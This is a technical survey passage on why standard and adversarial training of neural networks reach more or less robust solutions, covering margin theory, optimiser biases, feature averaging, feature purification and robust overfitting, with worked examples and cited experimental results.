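Weights rarely start at exactly zero, but ReLU networks can also fail to maximise the margin from ordinary random starts. Vardi and colleagues train a network with two hidden units on the inputs (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. Suppose the first unit is initially active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither. The second unit then receives no gradient and never changes, while the first grows and turns towards (0, 1). Standard initialisation schemes produce such a start with constant probability.

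Training approaches the KKT point with w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2 and the second unit at zero, where ‖θ‖₂² is 8. A network that uses one unit for each input satisfies the constraints with a squared norm of only about 3.9. The KKT point is not even a local optimum, because slightly tilting the first unit and giving the second small weights satisfies the constraints at a lower norm. As the angle between the inputs approaches 180 degrees, the ratio between the two norms grows without limit.

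The difference also matters for robustness. The network at the KKT point has a positive output only above the horizontal axis, so both inputs are 0.25 away from the nearest input with output zero. In the network with one unit for each input, that distance is about 1.03.

Adversarial training can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the ℓ2 radius is 0.2, the first unit starts along (0, 1), and the second is inactive throughout both perturbation balls. The second unit receives no gradient under any perturbation, so the first must fit both balls alone. This requires a squared norm of 40 for a worst-case output of 1, whereas two units could achieve the same output with about 4.8. The resulting network is robust at the training radius but has about an eighth of the attainable robust margin.

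Vardi and colleagues also identify conditions under which a KKT point reached by standard training is better than this.

| Network | Condition at the KKT point | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | None | Global optimum |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights | Every hidden unit has nonzero weights | Global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | Every hidden unit has nonzero weights | None, even locally |
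| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | Every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every example | Local optimum, perhaps not global |
| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | Same as above | None, even locally |
| Diagonal, three or more layers | Same as above | None, even locally |

The second row covers two-layer diagonal networks, but it is of little use when the ℓ1 minimum is sparse. Every zero in the predictor then corresponds to a hidden unit with zero weights, so the row's condition fails even if training has found the true minimum.

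These counterexamples, most of which use a specially chosen initialisation, show that KKT points can have a poor margin, but not how often large networks reach such points. In standard training, even a global optimum of the margin problem may not be robust, because it maximises the output at the training inputs rather than their distance from the decision boundary. On some clustered data, standard training reaches KKT points that are far from robust.

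### Other optimisers

In standard training, changing the optimiser changes the norm in the margin problem. *Flavors of Margin* proves this for steepest descent with infinitesimal steps in any norm. Once the network fits the data, the soft margin measured in that norm never falls, and any limit of the weights' direction is a KKT point of the problem with that norm in place of ‖θ‖₂. Coordinate descent therefore favours a small sum of absolute weights, and sign descent favours a small maximum absolute weight.

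These norms apply to the parameters, so their effect on the function depends on the architecture. In a diagonal linear network, the smallest ‖u‖₁ that produces a predictor w is Σⱼ √|wⱼ|, which favours sparse predictors more strongly than the ℓ1 norm of w does. Sign descent on the same network favours predictors whose largest entry is small.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the theory to two widely used optimisers. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so its updates resemble sign descent, and it favours solutions whose largest weight is small in magnitude. Muon works on whole weight matrices and favours solutions in which the largest spectral norm across the layers is small. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch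 a vector.

Their theorems need more assumptions. The direction of the weights must converge to one with a positive margin, and the learning rate must decay. For a two-layer network, the learning rate must fall faster than 1/√t but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is still infinite. The network must also be smooth in its weights, which excludes ReLU unless its rescaled gradients converge. These gradients did not appear to converge in their ReLU experiments, although each optimiser still achieved the largest margin in its predicted norm.

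The theorem leaves out the small constant that Adam normally adds to its denominator to prevent division by zero, because the constant would eventually dominate the denominator and make Adam behave like gradient descent. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, *Flavors of Margin* reports that Adam with the constant included first increased the margin that sign descent favours, then slowly reduced it and increased the Euclidean margin. The second phase appeared only at losses below 10⁻⁷, which a typical training run would not reach.

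A larger margin in the optimiser's own norm does not necessarily improve test accuracy. *Flavors of Margin* trained networks on labels generated by a small sparse network. Coordinate descent often generalised well, but its most accurate runs did not always have the largest margins. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent once training accuracy was perfect helped only slightly, and much less than using coordinate descent throughout. Early training, which the margin theorems do not describe, evidently mattered more than later training.

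### Networks that are not homogeneous

Offsets in deeper layers, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and many activation functions break homogeneity. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, cover networks that are nearly homogeneous, which means roughly that the deviation grows more slowly than ‖θ‖₂ᵏ. As the weights grow, the network approaches its homogenisation,

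f_H(θ; x) = lim as r → ∞ of f(rθ; x)/rᵏ,

and the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the margin problem for f_H. In one of their examples, a two-layer network with residual connections, the terms from those connections are linear in the weights and the rest are quadratic. Homogenisation removes the linear terms, so the residual connections do not appear in the limiting margin problem.

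Training must first bring the loss below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as the deviation grows. The KKT result also requires the network to be smooth in its weights. The theory does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, so it applies to standard residual image networks only if their usual batch normalisation is removed.

### Which results hold for adversarial training

Lv and Zhu's theorem covers adversarial training by gradient flow on homogeneous networks, and Tsilivis and colleagues prove the result for adversarial training of linear classifiers by steepest descent. The extensions to steepest descent on networks, to Adam and Muon, and to non-homogeneous networks have been proved only for standard training. *Flavors of Margin* leaves open whether its results could lead to adversarial training methods that need less data, and Gronich and Vardi ask what their results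 imply for robustness.

The result for steepest descent looks the easiest to extend, because the worst-case outputs gᵢ are homogeneous under an exact attack and the standard theorem already allows kinks. The results for Adam and Muon are harder to extend, because a minimum over perturbations can have kinks even if the network is smooth. The KKT result for non-homogeneous networks has the same problem.

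Experiments show that the choice of optimiser can affect robust test accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to separate 2s from 7s in MNIST. In standard training, gradient descent and sign descent had similar test accuracy. In adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.1 percentage points higher, averaged over three seeds, and it avoided robust overfitting. This is the opposite of what we would expect from linear models, where sign descent is a poor match for ℓ∞ attacks. With convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent did better.

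### How slowly the margin improves

All these theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, ask how quickly ordinary gradient descent gets there in a network small enough to analyse completely. It has one input variable and two ReLU units with fixed output weights:

f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂).

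The training set has two points, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1. Training is not adversarial. Robustness here means the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the boundary is at zero.

In this case the KKT point is the best possible solution, and gradient descent converges to it, but slowly. For almost every initialisation with an average exponential loss below 0.5, and any fixed step size up to 0.5, the distance to the decision boundary after t steps is below its maximum by an amount of order 1/ln t. This rate is both an upper and a lower bound on the gap, up to constant factors.

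The slowness comes from a difference between the two units that training never removes. Eventually each unit responds to only one training point. Every step then changes w₁ and b₁ by equal amounts, and w₂ and b₂ by equal and opposite amounts. The decision boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and is zero only by coincidence. The denominator grows like ln t.

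Suppose that w₁ starts at 2.85, w₂ at −0.25 and both offsets at zero, with a step size of 0.05. The boundary starts in the ideal place, and training moves it away. According to the update equations, it reaches about 0.21 after some 600 steps, and after a million steps it is still at about 0.10. Getting it down to 0.05 takes roughly 800 billion steps. For starts in this range, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a weaker bound that holds at every step t ≥ 7/α, where α is the step size:

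x* ≥ 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4αt)).

After a million steps this guarantees a displacement of only about 0.012.

A practical run can therefore come within about 10% of the best margin in this example, but not within a few per cent. Of 10,000 simulated runs with random initial weights and zero offsets, 2,368 fitted both points. For about a tenth of these, the theory predicts a limiting numerator of at least 1 in magnitude, and bringing the boundary within 0.01 of zero would take on the order of 10⁴⁴ steps or more.

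Cai and colleagues' bound on the gap between their modified margin and the true one also shrinks slowly, as (ln t)^(−1/k). For a network of degree k = 18, this factor is still about 0.86 after a million steps. The actual gap may be smaller, but the bound does not guarantee that the limiting margin problem describes a network at the end of an ordinary training run.

In adversarial training, once the summed robust exponential loss is below 1, every training point is at least ε from the decision boundary, even if training has not converged. Slow convergence then affects only the margin beyond ε and the choice among robust fits. Smorodinsky and colleagues do not analyse adversarial training. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster because they may contain the two-unit network, but their proof does not cover larger networks. Rescaling the steps by the loss speeds up convergence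 in linear models, but they warn that in ReLU networks the resulting large steps could overshoot and permanently switch units off.

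## Why standard training misses robust fits that adversarial training can learn

A KKT point of the margin problem can classify new data almost perfectly and still be far from robust. The clearest cases are data with many clusters in unrelated directions. Robust two-layer ReLU networks exist for such data, but standard training provably ends at a non-robust one.

### A hundred clusters

Suppose there are k cluster centres μⱼ in d dimensions, all of length √d and at right angles to one another, half with label yⱼ = +1 and half with yⱼ = −1. One way to classify them is to use the sum w = Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ as a linear classifier. Its output at centre μⱼ is w·μⱼ = yⱼd, because the other terms are zero, so every centre is on the correct side. The length of w is √(kd), so each centre lies d/√(kd) = √(d/k) from the decision boundary.

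A nearest-centre rule, which gives an input the label of the closest centre, also classifies every centre correctly. Any two centres are √(2d) apart, so the boundary halfway between them is √(d/2) from each. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, this distance is about 71, compared with 10 for the previous classifier.

The perturbation that defeats the summed classifier subtracts 1% of every centre with the input's label, including the input's own centre, and adds 1% of every centre with the opposite label. Each change is small, but the classifier adds up all hundred of them, and its output falls to zero. The nearest-centre rule still classifies the input correctly because it compares centres two at a time, and the input still contains 99% of its own centre and at most 1% of any other.

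Random noise rarely pushes an input across the boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate has a length of about 100, ten times as long as the perturbation, but its component along w has a standard deviation of only 1. A noisy input therefore crosses the boundary only if that component reaches ten standard deviations. The clean test error is practically zero, so measuring it does not reveal the weakness.

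No linear classifier can be more robust than w, because w already points in the maximum-margin direction. Adversarial training of a linear model against ℓ2 perturbations would find the same direction. Robustness beyond a radius of 10 requires a nonlinear classifier, and a small ReLU network is enough. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) construct one with a hidden unit for each cluster. Unit j computes σ(4μⱼ·x/d − 2) and has output weight yⱼ. Its pre-activation is 2 at its own cluster's centre and −2 at every other centre, so exactly one unit is active at each centre. At the centres, no perturbation shorter than √d/2 (50 in the example) changes the prediction. For noisy test inputs, they prove a radius of √d/8 with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

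### What standard training finds instead

Frei and colleagues prove that standard training does not find this network. Their data come from k Gaussian clusters whose centres have length √d and small inner products, with at least k(ln d)² training examples. By the KKT theorem of the previous section, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point once the average loss falls below 1/n. With high probability over the training set, every KKT point has a clean test error close to zero. But if each label has at least a constant share of the clusters, adding or subtracting a single vector of length of order √(d/k), depending on the label, flips the prediction on nearly every new example.

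The vector is a multiple of the sum of the signed centres, as in the linear example. It depends only on the data distribution, so the same vector works against every network that gradient flow might reach, whatever the width or initialisation. This fits the common observation that adversarial examples made for one network often work against others.

The result extends an earlier theorem from *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), which assumes that the training inputs themselves are nearly orthogonal. At every KKT point, a vector of length order √(d/n) flips every training example, although a network with a robust radius of order √d exists. The theorem does not cover test data, and it limits the training set size n to at most (d + 1)/3 even when the inputs are exactly orthogonal. In the paper's experiments, however, the same vector flipped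 almost all the examples in datasets much larger than the input dimension.

The offsets show why the robust network is not a KKT point. Take exactly orthogonal training inputs and a hidden unit with a positive output weight v. The KKT conditions require its weights and offset to be

w = v Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢxᵢ and b = v Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the unit is on at xᵢ, 0 if it is off, and anything in between at the kink. Suppose the offset b were zero or negative. Any negative example in the sum would then give the unit a negative pre-activation and switch it off, so it could not be in the sum after all. Only positive examples would remain, and they would make b positive, which is a contradiction unless the unit is zero. Every nonzero unit of this kind therefore has a positive offset and is on at every positive example, so its weights include all of them. The robust network needs large negative offsets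 to keep each unit silent outside its own cluster, and the KKT conditions rule these out.

The formal theorem requires an extremely high dimension unless the noise is very small. With d = 10,000 and 100 exactly orthogonal cluster centres, its assumptions hold only if the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.0024 per coordinate. With a standard deviation of 1, 100 clusters would require more than eight billion dimensions. The mechanism doesn't seem to need such high dimensions, since the calculation for the linear classifier holds in any dimension.

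In the example, if adversarial training with an exact attack at radius 30 drove the robust loss to zero, it could not end at such a solution, because the constraints of the adversarial margin problem exclude any network that a perturbation of length 10 can fool. This does not show that training would drive the robust loss to zero, and neither of these papers analyses adversarial training.

### How the activation function changes what units learn

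The KKT results describe the end of training but not how the units come to combine all the clusters. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, examine the early steps of training from very small initial weights. At first the weight vectors turn towards certain directions but barely grow. Later they grow while roughly keeping those directions, and the loss falls.

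With ReLU units, every positive centre that activates a positive unit pulls on it equally, whatever the angle between them. The unit therefore turns towards the average of the positive centres. Min and Vidal change this with an activation they call pReLU, which replaces the output σ(w·x) by

σ(w·x)^q / ‖w‖^(q−1).

For an input of length 1, this is the ReLU output multiplied by the (q − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. Each centre's pull is then proportional to that power, so nearby centres pull harder. The network is still homogeneous of degree 2.

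Suppose a unit's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with one positive centre and 0.6 with another. For q = 1, which is ordinary ReLU, the two centres pull on the unit equally and it turns towards their midpoint. For q = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which matches the unit's current direction, so it doesn't turn. For q = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, and the unit turns towards the nearer centre. This matches the paper's theorem on early training, in which units stay near the average direction if q = 1 but cannot approach it if q is at least 3.

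For k centres of length 1, an idealised classifier built from the average directions has a critical robustness radius of 1/√k, while one built from the individual centres has a radius of √2/2. After rescaling, these are the 10 and 71 of the earlier example. It remains a conjecture that training reaches these classifiers. The supporting theorem covers only the alignment phase, and its training set consists of the centres without noise.

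Their simulations support the conjecture. They trained networks of 2,000 units on ten noisy clusters in 1,000 dimensions, six of them positive. The ReLU networks ended close to the averaging classifier, while the networks with q = 3 ended close to the classifier with separate centres and were much more robust.

Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, where each digit forms a natural cluster. Robust accuracy against a strong ℓ∞ attack rose with q, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLU. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suspect the gain arose because the hidden representations varied in more directions than those of the ReLU network. In a third experiment, they merged the 256 categories of Caltech256 images into ten arbitrary groups and trained on features from a network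 fitted to other images. Larger q again improved both accuracy and robustness. If q is too large, however, the activation becomes nearly zero for almost all inputs and training stalls.

### Feature averaging and finer labels

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting in *Feature Averaging*. They fix the output weights, start from small random hidden weights and run ordinary gradient descent with logistic loss on exactly orthogonal clusters. After a finite number of steps, the weight vector of every positive unit is close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and the same holds for the negative units and the negative centres. The clean test error is then close to zero, but the robust test error is close to 100% at a radius of order √(d/k).

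The finite-time result matters because convergence to a KKT point can be logarithmically slow. This theorem shows that the network reaches the fragile solution within an ordinary training run and can stay there for a number of steps exponential in roughly √k. It requires even stronger conditions on the data. The dimension must be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least of order k⁷. With the constants set to 1, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. In simulations, Li and colleagues saw the same averaging with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, so the conditions are probably needed more for the proof than for the averaging itself.

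They then show that more detailed labels help. Each training example is labelled with the number of its cluster, and a network with k outputs learns to predict that number. The total predicted probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative ones determines whether an input is classified as positive or negative. Under similar conditions, gradient descent now aligns each unit with a single centre, and the resulting classifier is robust up to a radius of order √d. This is the best possible order, since the centres are only √(2d) apart.

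Fitting finer labels does not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which the weights of the unit for cluster j are μⱼ plus the sum of all cluster centres with the same positive or negative label. At centre μⱼ, the correct output is 2d, the outputs for other clusters with that label are d, and the rest are zero. The network identifies every cluster with almost zero loss, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips its positive-or-negative prediction. Robust and fragile fits therefore exist with either kind of label, and the labels change which one gradient descent reaches.

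The image experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch to separate either two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes or even and odd MNIST digits. Networks trained with all ten class labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-way task than networks trained with only two labels. In a separate experiment on the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network, the weights averaged the features of several classes when trained with two labels, but aligned with individual classes when trained with ten. This is weaker evidence about training from scratch, because the layers below had already learned to separate the ten classes.

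### How adversarial training purifies features

All the theorems so far in this section concern standard training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse both standard and adversarial training on the same data. They use a sparse coding model, in which each input is a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x = Mz + noise, y = sign(w*·z).

The columns of M are d orthogonal unit-length patterns, and z records how much of each pattern the input contains. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, where k now denotes the number of active patterns and is well below √d. Each nonzero entry has magnitude between 1/√k and 1 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The entries of w* are all of order 1, so every pattern matters about equally for the label.

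A linear classifier in the direction Mw* responds to all d patterns, so an ℓ2 perturbation of order 1/√d can change its prediction. A more robust classifier ignores every pattern whose measured strength is below about half of 1/√k and adds up the rest. An adversary must then create or remove whole patterns, which requires a perturbation of order 1/√k. Allen-Zhu and Li present their results using k = d^0.36 as one case. With d = 10,000, this gives about 28 active patterns and, ignoring constants, perturbation sizes of 0.01 for the linear classifier and 0.19 for the more robust one.

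A two-layer ReLU network can represent the better classifier if each unit matches one pattern and an offset sets weak signals to zero. Standard training comes close to finding this solution. At initialisation, some units happen to be slightly more aligned with a given pattern than other units are. As the offset rises, it sets the other units' outputs to zero, while the better-aligned units grow towards their patterns. After training, many units consist mostly of a single pattern, and the clean test error is close to zero.

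But each unit also picks up a little of almost every other pattern, because every gradient step adds a direction that correlates with the label on average, and all d patterns correlate slightly with the label. Allen-Zhu and Li call this remainder a dense mixture. It has little effect on clean inputs, which contain few patterns with varying signs. A clean input's component along the direction Mw* is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 in the example. An adversary with a radius of 0.19 can put the whole perturbation along that direction, about 19 times the clean component. The small contributions from all the active units then add up and flip the prediction.

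Networks trained with standard training provably have a robust test error close to 100% at a perturbation radius slightly below 1/√k. More data, weight decay and much longer training do not help, so the weakness does not come from overfitting to a small sample.

Adversarial training in their analysis starts from the network that standard training has produced. The attack is the fast gradient method. If g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input, then for ℓ2 perturbations the attack replaces x with x − εyg/‖g‖, which lowers the output on positive examples and raises it on negative ones. Apart from a weight that depends on the loss, the gradient step adds

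yx − εg/‖g‖

to the weights of each active unit. The average of yx is what built up the dense mixture in the first place. The second term subtracts whatever part of the mixture remains in g, and does so in the same direction for every example, so the mixture shrinks. Each unit's main pattern survives because the attack can remove only a small part of it.

Adversarial training is guaranteed to bring the robust test error close to zero against every perturbation of the given radius, not only those from the training attack. Unlike the convergence theorems for very wide networks, this result covers the exact worst case on new data, but it holds for only one kind of data. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's own neural tangent kernel cannot be robust at this radius, however they are trained. The units must therefore learn the patterns, which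 a fixed kernel cannot do.

On this account, adversarial training only slightly changes the network that standard training produces. After standard training, each unit's weight vector has a cosine near 0 with its random starting value and near 1 with its value after adversarial training. AlexNet and ResNet-34 showed a similar tendency on CIFAR-10. Clean training gave ResNet-34 over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and adversarial training from that point gave over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy.

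Several features of the analysis are artificial. The offsets follow a preset schedule, the network adds random noise to each pre-activation, and adversarial training starts from a clean-trained network instead of the usual random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li report that this starting point works no worse in practice, and they expect training from random weights to avoid building up the mixture at all.

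### When the attack removes the easier feature

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) follow adversarial training from random weights and describe a larger change. Their inputs consist of patches, like the small regions of an image that a convolutional network processes. Each class has a robust feature u, which appears strongly in a few patches, as a cat's ears might, and a non-robust feature v, which appears weakly in many, like a faint texture. The features are separate coordinate directions, and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, which is more than the strength of the weak feature but much less than that of the strong one.

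A network can bring the standard training loss close to zero by relying only on u or only on the weak feature v. Only the network that relies on u is robust, because the adversary can erase v from every patch and add the weak feature of another class.

Training decides between them by speed. The network is a two-layer convolutional one with a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero. A unit's weights are roughly Au + Bv. While the weights are small, each step increases them by amounts proportional to

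A² Σ α³ for the robust feature and B² Σ β³ for the non-robust one,

where α and β are the feature strengths and each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature. In the simulation by Li and Li, one patch has the strong feature at strength 2 and fifteen have the weak one at strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so B grows faster. Because growth speeds up as the weights increase, a moderate advantage becomes decisive. If A and B start equal and follow these rates continuously, A has grown only by a factor of about 2.1 when B takes off. The network then fits the data using v, the loss gradient fades, and A has little left to learn from.

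In the setting analysed, standard training provably ends with a clean test error near zero and a robust test error near 100%. Adversarial training in the same setting perturbs each input with one gradient step, clipped to radius ε, and goes through two phases.

In the first phase the weights are small, so the network's input gradient is small and the attack barely moves the inputs. Training proceeds much as it would without an adversary, and B grows. The second phase begins once B is large enough for the attack to reach full strength and remove the weak feature from its patches. The cubic growth term now depends on the feature strength that remains after the attack. With ε = 1.2, the weak feature falls from 1 to below zero, where the unit is off, so B stops growing. The strong feature falls only from 2 to 0.8, so its growth term drops from 8 to about 0.5 but stays positive, and A keeps growing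 and eventually dominates.

The first phase depends on the attack used in the proof, because FGSM always uses the full ε and would cancel the weak feature from the first step. Unlike the attacks in the adversarial KKT theorem, the attack in the proof also depends on the scale of the weights until it reaches the cutoff.

If the input dimension is large enough, the trained network classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation, and its robust test error is close to zero. As in the sparse coding result, training against a one-step attack makes the network robust to the worst allowed perturbation. The theorem does not cover deep networks or multi-step attacks such as PGD.

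The simulation, with 100 training examples and two classes, showed both phases. For about 150 steps, the network learned mainly the weak feature, reaching perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy against PGD. After that, the weak feature's growth slowed, while the strong feature and robust accuracy began to rise.

For real images, Li and Li had to construct the robust and non-robust features. They generated one set of images to match the internal representations of a standard network, which they treated as non-robust, and another to match those of an adversarially trained network, which they treated as robust. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN, networks given standard training mostly learned to classify the non-robust set, and adversarial training shifted accuracy towards the robust set. This test is partly circular, because they defined robust features as whatever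 an adversarially trained network represents.

The two theories differ on what adversarial training changes. In the patch model, standard training barely learns the robust feature, so a network that started from the clean solution would have to turn its weights substantially to become robust. In the sparse coding model, standard training already learns the useful patterns, and adversarial training only has to purify them by removing a small contamination. The ResNet-34 weights stayed close to their clean-trained directions, which favours purification when training starts from a clean network. This is weaker evidence about training from random weights, where there are no clean-trained units to compare against.

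## When memorising the training set harms robustness and when it does not

In the theorems on purified and robust features, adversarial training reaches low robust test error. Deep networks trained this way on images usually do not. They resist attacks on nearly every training image and classify most new images correctly, but an attacker can still fool them on about half of those new images. Several theories now describe when fitting the training set this closely harms robustness, which depends largely on how much of the useful signal the attack can remove.

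### Robust overfitting in image networks

In standard training, practitioners usually train for as long as they can because test error tends to keep falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this practice reduces robustness in adversarial training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error against a ten-step PGD attack dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling.

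They found the same pattern on four datasets. In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm | Radius ε | Best (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
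| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows come from public pretrained models that Rice and colleagues trained further, and the final ℓ∞ figure varied a lot between epochs. The paper's text gives the ImageNet ℓ2 radius as 128/255 instead of 76/255.

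Stopping training early removes most of this damage. It also led researchers to reassess several years of apparent progress. TRADES, a popular refinement of adversarial training, had a reported robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, but the error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Plain PGD training with the same architecture and evaluation attack reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint, so the reported advantage of TRADES came from comparing an early TRADES checkpoint with a late PGD one.

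Choosing the checkpoint by its test error is slightly unfair because it uses the test set to select the model. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on them. The ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Using a smaller network does not help. Wider networks generally had lower robust test error, both at their best and at the end of training, although the error rose at some intermediate widths. At every width, the error still rose from its best value by the end of training. Training to the end with penalties on the weights or either of two forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by a standard classifier, which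 brought the error down to 40.2%.

Robust overfitting is a rise in robust test error during training. It differs from the robust generalisation gap, which *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy at a given point. Early stopping prevents the rise, but a best robust test error of 43% is still far above the clean error. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the CIFAR-10 run ended with almost zero robust training error, nearly 50% robust test error and slightly under 20% clean test error, so the robust generalisation gap was about 50 points.

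*Does Order Matter* (2026) calls robust generalisation a persistent challenge. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly alleviate.

### A classifier that is robust only around its training points

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct a classifier that behaves like these networks. They start with an ordinary classifier that is accurate on clean inputs but easy to attack. They then overwrite its output in a ball of radius ε around each training input:

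f(x) = yᵢ if x is within ε of a training input xᵢ, and f_clean(x) otherwise.

Suppose inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. Then the balls around training examples with different labels never overlap, so f classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation. Overwriting does not harm clean accuracy, because any genuine input inside a ball has the same label as the training example at its centre. But a new input usually lies outside all the balls, where f is as vulnerable to perturbations as the original classifier.

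This function still accurately classifies clean inputs away from the training points, unlike the similar function in the convergence proof for wide ReLU networks.

Memorising in this way takes fairly few extra parameters. A ReLU network needs on the order of d parameters to measure the distance to one training input, and two more units turn that distance into an on-off signal. Covering n training inputs therefore takes about nd extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million.

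A classifier that is robust on new data can need far more parameters than one that memorises the training set. Li and Li prove that for some data distributions, any ReLU network needs a number of parameters exponential in d to bring its robust test error below a constant, even though the classes are well separated and a network of polynomial size classifies clean inputs almost perfectly. However, this is a worst-case result, and it does not show that natural images follow such a distribution. The difference in size also shows only that memorising takes fewer parameters, not that gradient descent will lead to it.

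### How training can end in memorisation

Li and Li study training on inputs made of patches. One patch contains the signal yμ, where y is the label and μ is a fixed vector, and the others contain Gaussian noise orthogonal to μ. The signal has a larger norm than the noise in any single patch, and all labels are correct. They train a two-layer convolutional network whose units raise their inputs to an odd power q, such as 3.

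For training example i, the output multiplied by the label splits into two parts, S + Vᵢ. The first part comes from how well the weights match the signal. The second comes from how well they match the noise in that particular example. The attack in the analysis may change only the signal patch, and only along μ, so at full strength it turns the output into

(1 − ε/‖μ‖)^q S + Vᵢ.

Li and Li choose an attack radius that leaves only about 1/√d of the signal. With d = 10,000 and q = 3, about 1% of the signal remains, and it contributes about a millionth of S.

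Training minimises a mixture of the clean loss and the robust loss, and it passes through three stages:

- S grows, mainly because of the clean loss, until the network can classify clean inputs by their signal.
- S almost stops growing. The clean loss is already small, and the perturbed inputs contain too little signal to increase S much further.
- The robust loss is still high, so the noise parts grow. Each Vᵢ increases until it alone is enough to classify example i, whatever the attack does to the signal.

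A new example contains different noise, which the network has not memorised. Without an attack, S is large enough to give the right answer. An attack removes almost all of S, so the prediction depends on noise unrelated to the label. The clean test error and the robust training error therefore go to zero, while the robust test error is at least about 50%.

The same network could represent a much better fit, so the exponential lower bound does not explain this outcome. If all its weights pointed along μ and were large enough, the network would classify every example correctly under this attack, even with only a small remainder of the signal, and the loss would go to zero without memorisation. Training does not find this fit because the noise parts grow faster than the weakened signal part.

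The theorem requires the clean loss to have some weight in the mixture, so it does not cover pure adversarial training. The early growth of S, and with it the clean accuracy, depends on the clean loss.

In a simulation with 20 training examples and a signal of length 10, Li and Li observed the three stages. The network reached 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training set, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But they set the perturbation radius to 10, which allows an attacker to erase the signal and leave no information about the label, so no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy. The simulation therefore shows that the network memorised noise, but not that training failed to find a robust classifier that existed.

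They also trained networks of different sizes on real images. On CIFAR-10, widening a residual network by factors of 2, 5 and 10 raised robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6%. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, the three smallest networks predicted the same digit for every image and had a robust training accuracy of 11.7%, although networks of that size could learn the clean task. The two largest exceeded 99%. As the networks grew, the robust generalisation gap stayed large at first, then slowly narrowed. This fits the idea that memorising requires extra capacity, but it does not show whether the networks memorised noise in the way the theory describes.

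### Memorising noise without losing robustness

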